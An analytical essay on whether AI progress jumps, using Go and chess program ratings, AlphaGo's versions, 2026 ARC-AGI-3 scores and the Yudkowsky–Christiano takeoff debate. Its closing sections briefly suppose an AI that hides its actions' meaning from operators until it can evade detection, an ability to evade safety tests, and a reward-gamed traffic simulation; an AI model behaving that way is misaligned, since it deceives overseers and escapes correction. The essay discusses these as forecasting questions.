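Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A weaker player can start with several free moves, called handicap stones, so players often express a difference in strength as a number of stones. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Each amateur rank is worth roughly one stone, while professionals have their own dan grades, which are closer together in strength.

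Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The records behind this estimate are patchy, especially for the 1980s, when programs rarely played in human tournaments. One comes from the Ing Challenge, which offered prizes to programs that beat strong young players with smaller and smaller handicaps. The record handicap fell by a little under one stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall at all over another three years. Later ratings from an online Go server are more reliable, and they show the program Zen gaining close to one dan a year from 2009.

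A slower estimate is also defensible. In 1997, three trainee professionals each gave a program an 11-stone handicap, and two of them lost. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a game with that handicap as a test at about the 6-kyu level. By 2012 the best programs were at about 5 dan, a gain of ten ranks, or two-thirds of a stone a year. They were still well short of the top professionals. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat one of those professionals, Yoshio Ishida, but with a four-stone handicap.

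### Four versions of AlphaGo

AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Its first version, now called AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none in October 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. According to DeepMind (2017), Master also beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, that May. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, followed in October.

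In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the four versions in a tournament with five seconds per move. The figure for Crazy Stone is approximate and comes from a chart DeepMind published with the results. GPUs and TPUs are processors that run neural networks quickly.

| Program | Date | Processors used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
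| Crazy Stone | 2015 or earlier | Not given | About 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie's rating at about 3,700. That would make him level with AlphaGo Lee and more than 1,100 points below Master, although human and program ratings may not have the same zero point.

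The largest gaps in the table are hard to verify. Zero's lead of 1,446 points over AlphaGo Lee implies about one loss in 4,000 games, and no match was long enough to test that. Estimates of such large gaps depend on games against players of intermediate strength, many of them other versions of AlphaGo, and the gaps could be exaggerated if those versions shared weaknesses. The smaller gap between Zero and Master is better supported. Zero won their match 89 games to 11, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points, close to the 327 in the table.

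Handicap games provide a separate check on the strength of AlphaGo's first version. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), AlphaGo ran on a single machine, gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and still won 77% of the games, which suggests that it was about five stones stronger. The full version, which ran on many machines, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, so it was almost a stone stronger again. Its total lead over Crazy Stone of nearly six stones is close to what the ratings imply.

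### How many years ahead?

Comparing AlphaGo with the earlier trend requires converting stones into Elo points. Silver, Huang and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur dan, so one stone a year is 230 points a year, and two-thirds of a stone is 153. The table applies AI Impacts' formula for the size of a discontinuity to each version.

| New program | Compared with | Elo gain | Months between them | Years ahead, at 230 points a year | Years ahead, at 153 points a year |
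|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Crazy Stone | 1,244 | 0 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 10 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master | 327 | 9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Crazy Stone | 3,285 | 24 | 12.3 | 19.4 |

No single version of AlphaGo reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on either baseline, but the four versions together exceed it on both. AlphaGo was a moderate discontinuity if it counts as one advance that took two years, or four smaller jumps in quick succession if each version counts as a separate advance.

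The results also depend on the starting point, which the table takes to be Crazy Stone just reaching 1,900 in October 2015. If some program had already been that strong in 2012, the progress would have taken three more years. AlphaGo Fan would then be only 2.4 years ahead on the faster baseline, and the whole series would be 9.3 years ahead, just under the threshold. Other groups had also started using neural networks for Go before AlphaGo appeared. According to Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, their progress would narrow AlphaGo's lead slightly but not remove it.

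The conversion from stones to points is least reliable for the strongest players. It describes amateur players, and a difference of one stone probably decides more games between very strong players than between weaker ones. If so, Zero's lead of 3,285 points over Crazy Stone is worth fewer than 14 stones, or fewer than 14 years of progress at a stone a year.

The break looked larger to people who counted only wins against professionals in games without a handicap. Programs had none before October 2015, and five months later one had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver, Huang and colleagues write that people had thought even the first such win was at least a decade away. Extending the faster trend from Crazy Stone's rating gives a program as strong as AlphaGo Fan in early 2021 and one as strong as AlphaGo Lee in late 2023. The slower trend gives late 2023 and late 2027. The forecast was therefore pessimistic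 even by the earlier record, and that pessimism explains part of the surprise.

Over a longer period, progress looks slower still. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017.

### The effect of computing power

Some of AlphaGo Fan's lead came from running on far more hardware than earlier Go programs. The full version, with 176 GPUs, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which had 8. That win rate corresponds to about 210 Elo points. Without those points, AlphaGo Fan would have been 4.5 years ahead on the faster baseline instead of 5.4.

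But the earlier trend also depended on better computers. Grace's 2013 report found that each doubling of computing power added around 100 points to a Go program, with diminishing returns, and that hardware could account for about half of progress. Measuring AlphaGo's lead in software alone therefore requires removing hardware gains from the trend also, which halves the yearly rate from 230 points to 115.

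| Comparison | Elo gain | Earlier points per year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan as it played | 1,244 | 230 | 5.4 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 1,034 | 230 | 4.5 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, against the software trend | 1,034 | 115 | 9.0 |
| The same, if its GPUs were worth another 300 points | 734 | 115 | 6.4 |

The 300 points in the last row are an illustration, equal to three doublings at 100 points each. Correcting only AlphaGo for hardware therefore makes the break smaller, while correcting the trend too can make it larger. The result also depends heavily on how much of past progress came from hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in several fields, including chess and Go. If the share in Go had been 94%, software alone would have added about 14 points a year, and the 1,034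 points would represent 75 years of software progress.

Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee while using a twelfth as many TPUs, so more processors during play cannot explain the later gains. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested what the new network design contributed. Changing to a residual network, which has shortcuts between its layers, added over 600 points. Using one network to both choose moves and judge positions, instead of two separate networks, added about 600 more. At the earlier rate of 230 points a year, each change equalled about two and a half years of progress.

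These gains appeared steep in calendar time but gradual in training time. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly and passed AlphaGo Lee's after 36 hours. Someone who followed only the record for playing strength would have seen several years' worth of progress at once.

The teams working on Go had also grown. Grace reported in 2013 that individuals, pairs of programmers and university groups wrote most Go programs. The 2016 AlphaGo paper has 20 authors and came from a company that could supply well over a thousand processors. Go programs improved suddenly after this sharp increase in effort, so the earlier rate of progress shows only what much smaller teams had achieved.

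### The steady rise of chess programs

Chess programs have a longer and better record of playing strength. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings. Using these ratings, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Grace's report finds an average improvement of about 50 points a year over four decades and describes progress since the 1960s as smooth on the scale of years, except in the five years before 2013.

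The biggest jump came at the end of 2008, when AI Impacts puts the top rating four years ahead of the trend. (Another of its pages dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years.) At 50 points a year, that means the rating rose about 250 points between two annual lists, 200 more than expected. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead, but the SSDF had also moved to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. If the new leader gained as much from them as the average program, its software accounts for about 130 points, which is roughly a year and a half ahead of the trend. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also show a jump at about that time, so the new program was a real advance. The SSDF's top rating then rose little until at least 2012.

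The SSDF list tests programs on standard hardware, so it leaves out IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on a special-purpose machine and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A list that included every machine might have shown less even progress. However, Grace also reprints a longer history of chess ratings that includes Deep Blue, and still judges the overall progress to be smooth.

Hardware and software both kept making chess programs stronger after 2013. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish on typical computers from 2013 and 2021. The newer computer was about eight times faster, which closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap between the old program and the new one. The old program needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one.

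AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess, which makes the contrast with Go especially clear. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates AlphaZero's 2017 rating at just below 3,500, based on a small chart with unclear labels. The highest SSDF rating was 3,529 in 2019, and subtracting 50 points a year gives about 3,430 for 2017. If the two scales are comparable, AlphaZero was less than a year and a half ahead of the trend. Chess programmers had spent decades improving conventional programs, and a powerful new method had much less room to surpass them than it had in Go.

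AI Impacts has not published a comparable study of Go. It has heard the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in one system's ability to play several games, but says it has not investigated this. It asks whether anyone had tried to improve that ability before. If nobody had, a sudden improvement would be weak evidence about measures that people had long been trying to raise.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

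AlphaGo and AlphaZero trained on the games they played. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts general AI models into interactive games that are new to them, and they have to work out what to do as they play. People can solve all of the games. The best model available at the test's release in March scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation reported scores of 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

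On the same day, the foundation also reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. This harness had features designed by OpenAI for managing what the model keeps in view, while the 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness. Changing the harness added 37 percentage points, more than the best score rose between July and September. The higher figure can't be compared with the March and July scores without knowing how the earlier models would have done with similar help.

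Progress seems to speed up on the comparable scores. The best score rose by about 7 percentage points a month between March and July and by about 24 a month after that. However, much of the difference depends on the scale. If the scores were expected results against a fixed opponent, the Elo formula would convert them to about −920, −146 and +90. The rise would then be nearly constant, at about 190 Elo points a month in the first period and 175 in the second. ARC-AGI-3 scores are not results against an opponent, so this conversion only illustrates how steady improvement could appear as acceleration in percentage points.

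The first rise cannot be expressed as years of progress at an earlier rate, because this test had no earlier trend. The second rise, of 32.5 points, took about 1.4 months. At the rate of the first rise, the only earlier trend, it would have taken about 4.4 months, so GPT-6 Astra was about three months ahead of a line through the two previous scores. That is a very small discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, although two scores are too few for a reliable trend.

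Publishing the test may also have contributed to the rapid rise. Grace's report warns that easily measured abilities can improve faster than others when developers use the measure to guide their work. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that models had become much better at these games by September. We would need results from other tests of the same models over the same months to tell whether their wider abilities rose as abruptly.

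## Do these cases count for or against a continuous takeoff?

AlphaGo is modest evidence that AI progress can break sharply from a trend, though few people had been working in its field. The other cases are weaker evidence for either side, because their jumps took place within one training run or affected one narrow skill. But they show that an unexpected skill can appear while broad measures of performance rise smoothly, so some dangerous abilities could arrive suddenly even in a continuous takeoff.

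### AlphaGo Zero and the foom debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes their positions in its summary of the later arguments. Hanson expected gradual change over decades or longer, with many inventors building on one another's work. Yudkowsky expected AI to become far more intelligent than people within a few hours to a few years, a process he calls "foom".

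In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to be saying that strong AI would need a lot of knowledge about each field and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over the centuries, and it played better than earlier versions. It also had a simpler design and came from one laboratory.

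Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs had gone in just two years from never seriously challenging professionals to being far beyond them. His main argument for foom had been recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one still. AlphaGo had improved very fast without any such loop. He conceded that it was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. Although the case fits his view, he admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

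Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers already had simple, general tools that beat people at narrow jobs, such as sorting lists and fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. Software that does a broad job usually combines many simple tools in complicated ways, so we can learn little from one simple program about how complex a general intelligence has to be. Hanson thought the best evidence would come from systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain.

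This is a good answer about Go, but evidence from broader systems could still count against Hanson's view. In a 2021 written conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky also cited GPT-3's generality against Hanson. GPT-3 bears more directly on Hanson's question because it was a single network that could attempt many kinds of task.

Neither system settles whether takeoff will be continuous, because a simple design can still improve in small steps. AI Impacts considers whether intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm. If nobody has found that algorithm yet, discovering it might cause a jump. If researchers already have it and only need more computing power, progress would ordinarily be steady. So Yudkowsky could be right that the design is simple and still be wrong about a discontinuity.

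### Small changes and large effects

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published the 2021 conversation that November (MIRI, 2021). It began with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*, which argues that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly worse one that will already transform the world.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before a powerful one, but not that it will have nearly as much effect. An AI with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have much less than 95% of the ability. He points out that little of the technology in AlphaGo was new, counting everything it borrowed, including the basic mathematics of neural networks and Google's processors. AlphaGo's technical forerunners had appeared one after another, but Go strength did not rise smoothly with them.

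He also uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, one neutron leads to

neutrons after n generations = kⁿ

With k = 0.999, the expected number after 10,000 generations is about 0.00005, so the reaction has died out. With k = 1.001, it is about 22,000. Increasing k by 0.2% is therefore enough to make a reaction that would have died out grow exponentially. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI may have a similar threshold.

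Christiano replies that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. If some system could foom in a day, he says, another system years earlier could have done it in a month, so the slower foom would have happened first. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he describes AI output doubling once a year until AI takes over the research, then in six months, then in three. If each doubling took half as long as the last, all the faster doublings would fit into a single year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. So growth can also become extremely fast in Christiano's scenario, but systems with a large effect come before the fastest stretch.

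AlphaGo did not design its successors, so we can't use it to judge which of them is right about self-improvement. It is evidence only about the more general claim that small technical changes can produce large gains in ability.

### The investment argument

Christiano thinks progress in a field jumps when its best results stop coming from individual programmers and start coming from a large laboratory. He attributes AlphaGo's success to how few people had tried hard to build strong Go programs, which let DeepMind find big improvements that nobody had looked for. He expects such improvements to be much harder to find in an industry where many companies already spend as much as they can.

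In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano explains this by arguing that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that any large improvement will take a lot of work. He considers this a strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

Christiano's argument doesn't depend on AlphaGo having been a small jump. He first called it a jump of a few years, but then calculated a larger one. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, and that programs had previously improved by about 200 points a year. At that rate, the gain was 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Subtracting some years for extra hardware and exaggerated ratings gave seven to nine, but his overall best guess was about ten.

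Yudkowsky objected to an earlier version of this estimate, which measured progress in handicap stones. He worried that someone looking back could choose whichever measure made the result look predictable. Christiano had put AlphaGo about five years ahead when he counted in stones. When he recalculated in Elo points, the measure Yudkowsky preferred, his best guess rose to ten years, which he agreed was a lot more.

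Chess gives the investment argument some independent support. Programmers had worked much harder on chess than on Go, and AlphaZero seems to have been only slightly ahead of the chess trend. Yudkowsky had expected DeepMind's programs to cause a jump in that trend, though he said he had no strong opinion. However, two games are a small sample, and the rules of chess may also leave less room for improvement.

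How much AlphaGo should change anyone's mind depends on how likely such a jump was on each view:

new odds of a discontinuous takeoff = old odds × P(jump if takeoff is discontinuous) ÷ P(jump if takeoff is continuous)

Suppose someone starts with a one-in-three chance of a discontinuous takeoff and thinks that view made a jump in a neglected field like Go 60% likely. Seeing the jump should raise their estimate to 38% if they think the continuous view made it 50% likely, or to 60% if they think the continuous view made it only 20% likely. Christiano says his continuous view predicts easier gains in neglected fields, which would make the change small. But he offered this explanation after AlphaGo, and admitted that he didn't know in much detail how progress in board games had gone.

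### Where the investment argument could fail

Yudkowsky suggests that even in a large industry, the decisive system might come from a neglected and unusual branch of AI, where one company invests a billion dollars before anyone else has invested a hundred million. Christiano thinks this unlikely, because he expects the dangerous systems to be clear examples of technology that already earns a great deal of money. He grants that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending rose very abruptly, for example from $100 billion in all previous research to $1 trillion in a single year.

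Some thresholds may also exist however much money people spend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes jumps that happen because little earlier work had been done from jumps caused by physical facts. The Wright brothers got far ahead partly because so few people were working on flight. A fission bomb needs a chain reaction, so an almost complete one is useless even after an enormous research programme. AlphaGo's jump seems to be due to how little earlier work had been done on Go, so it doesn't help show that general intelligence has a threshold like fission's.

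Christiano treats nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what he finds plausible for AI. He notes that even the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky replied that he expects AI to differ from other technologies, and that this is much of why he fears it.

Yudkowsky also looked for a jump in a field with more investment. In his November 2021 conversation with Christiano, he pointed to EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He said the result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI, since DeepMind had put substantial effort into its own project. But a surprising result from a rival team would falsify that view only if it were well ahead of an existing trend in how much play the best programs needed.

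The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 raises the same difficulty. It happened in a heavily funded industry, which seems to count against Christiano, but the test was too new for developers to have spent years trying to raise their scores on it.

### Other arguments for a discontinuity

AI Impacts collected the main reasons people give for expecting a jump near the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the list's compiler says the debate had changed disappointingly few minds and that much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. Some of the arguments follow, with AI Impacts' replies.

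| Argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| Humans became far more successful than other apes after a small evolutionary change | Evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so it could have missed easy improvements that developers would look for |
| AI that improves AI will create a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common, and few become fast and powerful enough to dominate |
| Once one AGI exists, its owners can run a huge number of copies | New software usually replaces software that is only slightly worse and already has many copies |
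| The first AI to match people in every necessary skill will be far better than them in some | The same should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large discontinuities are rare |
| AGI may start at a high level on measures that nobody could raise before | An important new trait should also affect older, broader measures, such as how well people turn resources into profit |

Small image models could draw a blue triangle soon after they learned the last attribute it required. The argument from uneven skills is similar, in that a job that needs many skills could become automatable soon after AI learns the last of them. But people can often supply a missing skill themselves. A designer can correct the spelling on a generated sign, so an image generator can be useful before it learns to spell.

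AI Impacts would take the argument from AlphaZero more seriously if recent AI had produced at least one substantial discontinuity in a measure that people had already tried to improve. AlphaGo arguably qualifies if its four versions count as one advance, since programmers had worked on Go for three decades. By this standard, AlphaGo should make a discontinuity near AGI seem somewhat more likely. AI Impacts adds that a single jump among many areas of AI would not show where to expect another.

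### From a game to a takeoff

Anyone who uses one of these cases as evidence for a discontinuous takeoff has to generalise from a single skill to general ability, from a training run to the best available systems, from a simulator to the real world, and from ability to economic or strategic effect.

A jump in one skill may barely affect general ability. If general ability were the average of 100 equally important skills, raising one of them from 0 to 100 would add one point. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. The hide-and-seek agents did poorly on the shelter-building task, which showed that they hadn't become general builders. Parti's ability to write text in images improved most visibly between the two model sizes where its general image quality improved least. Yudkowsky argues that a narrow system can still be evidence of how fast AI can gain ability. That is true,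 but AlphaGo refutes only the claim that AI progress never jumps, which Christiano doesn't make.

Jumps during training also fail to count against a continuous takeoff, but for a different reason. Christiano's argument is about how much better a finished system is than the ones others could have built earlier. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, it would probably have been worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that could transform it. He expects frequent sudden improvements in individual projects, but not in the best systems available. The jumps in the hide-and-seek agents' tactics and AlphaZero's openings happened within individual projects, and neither put a finished system far ahead of its competitors.

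AlphaGo passes this test because it was much stronger than any other available program. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether progress was also sudden inside DeepMind, and how good its second-best attempt was. If DeepMind had unpublished prototypes of intermediate strength, its engineers may have seen fairly steady progress while everyone else saw a jump. The jump would still matter for takeoff, because outsiders could not have used the prototypes to prepare.

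A jump during training can also matter if developers use a system before they finish or release it. Yudkowsky imagines a laboratory that is already using an AI for internal experiments when the next version turns out to be much better at building AI. The laboratory would not detect a change from the past week by comparing finished systems, as Christiano does.

Simulators let some agents improve far faster than they could in the real world. The hide-and-seek agents needed about 110 million games to learn ramp defence. At a minute per game, playing that many in one real arena would take about 209 years. Their box surfing also relied on physics that real boxes don't obey. Go and chess don't have this mismatch because a simulated game is the same as a real one, and image generators need no simulator because they learn from existing pictures.

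Yudkowsky warns against relying on the slowness of the world for safety. People had the complete rules of Go, yet took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He doubts that an AI able to learn so quickly would need centuries of human-style experience to learn about everything else. The Go example doesn't show whether he is right, because a program can generate almost unlimited games, whereas a new drug has to be tested on patients. But prior knowledge can greatly reduce the need for practice, as it seems to have done for the web-trained agents in *AgentGarten*.

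Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most about the last step, from ability to effect. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, noticed this during the conversation with Christiano and colleagues. Yudkowsky allowed that AI might take a couple of years to go from subhuman to superhuman if it progressed as AlphaGo did, and Christiano expected roughly the same. Much of their dispute was about how strongly earlier systems would already have changed the world.

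Christiano thinks new inventions usually start small and become industries as people improve them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and by then many more people were working on flight. Yudkowsky thinks laws and habits will keep imperfect AI from having much effect. His example is a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations well but is worth almost nothing because of the other 1%. If he is right, a smooth rise in ability could have little effect for years and then a very large one.

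Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of improvement is the same. AlphaGo was the opposite case, a sudden gain in ability with little direct effect on the economy.

| Case | Skill to general ability | Training run to best available systems | Simulator to world | Ability to effect |
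|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use in hide-and-seek | Fails: little transfer to new tasks | Fails: the jumps are within one run and there is no earlier record | Fails: too many games, and unrealistic physics | Fails: no use outside the game |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Fails: chess only | Fails: the finished program was close to the trend | Holds: simulated chess is real chess | Fails: little effect outside chess |
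| AlphaGo | Fails: Go only | Holds: far ahead of other programs | Holds: simulated Go is real Go | Fails: little direct economic effect |
| Parti's writing | Fails: general quality improved little | Unclear: the comparison is between sizes, not dates | Holds: it learned from real pictures | Partly holds: correct signs are useful, but their value is unmeasured |

### Dangerous skills behind a smooth average

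Smooth overall progress also doesn't prove that no dangerous skill can appear suddenly. Suppose an AI is scored on 100 skills, and each month a different four jump from 0 to 100. Its average score rises by four points a month for 25 months. If one of the skills is breaking into computer networks, we can't tell from the average when the AI will gain it.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives a similar explanation of why technology as a whole usually improves steadily. Each component may go quickly from not working to working, but a technology has many components, and people can often get fair results without some of them. Overall progress can therefore be smooth even when individual components improve abruptly, which is reassuring only if the danger depends on overall progress.

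Christiano's argument allows for such surprises. He expects usefulness to rise smoothly because developers are trying to increase it. In *Takeoff speeds*, he discusses why humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees and observes that features nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". Developers may never measure a dangerous skill, let alone try to improve it. OpenAI did not know that box surfing was possible until its agents did it. In the traffic simulation by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, even tracking the training reward would not have revealed the problem, because the reward rose as the agents' behaviour got worse.

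AI Impacts would reply that an important new trait should show up in older, broader measures. This argument is strongest for traits that people want and can sell. An ability to evade safety tests might be very important but add nothing to profits, and economic statistics could record the damage from a cyberattack only after the attack. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it may not have properly examined how new technologies affect very broad measures.

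Yudkowsky describes a case in which a small gain in ability would completely change what an AI does. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators might still be caught, so it has a reason to wait and would look harmless. Once it is certain it can hide everything, it has a reason to act. This scenario assumes that the AI wants something its operators would forbid and can judge its chances of being caught. The game agents and image generators provide no evidence for either assumption.

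These cases also don't show that dangerous skills will usually improve abruptly. Passing in simulated football improved over weeks of training, and models that draw text may get more letters right long before they can spell a whole sign correctly. Whether developers get a warning depends on whether they test for the particular skill, often enough and with a score that gives partial credit.
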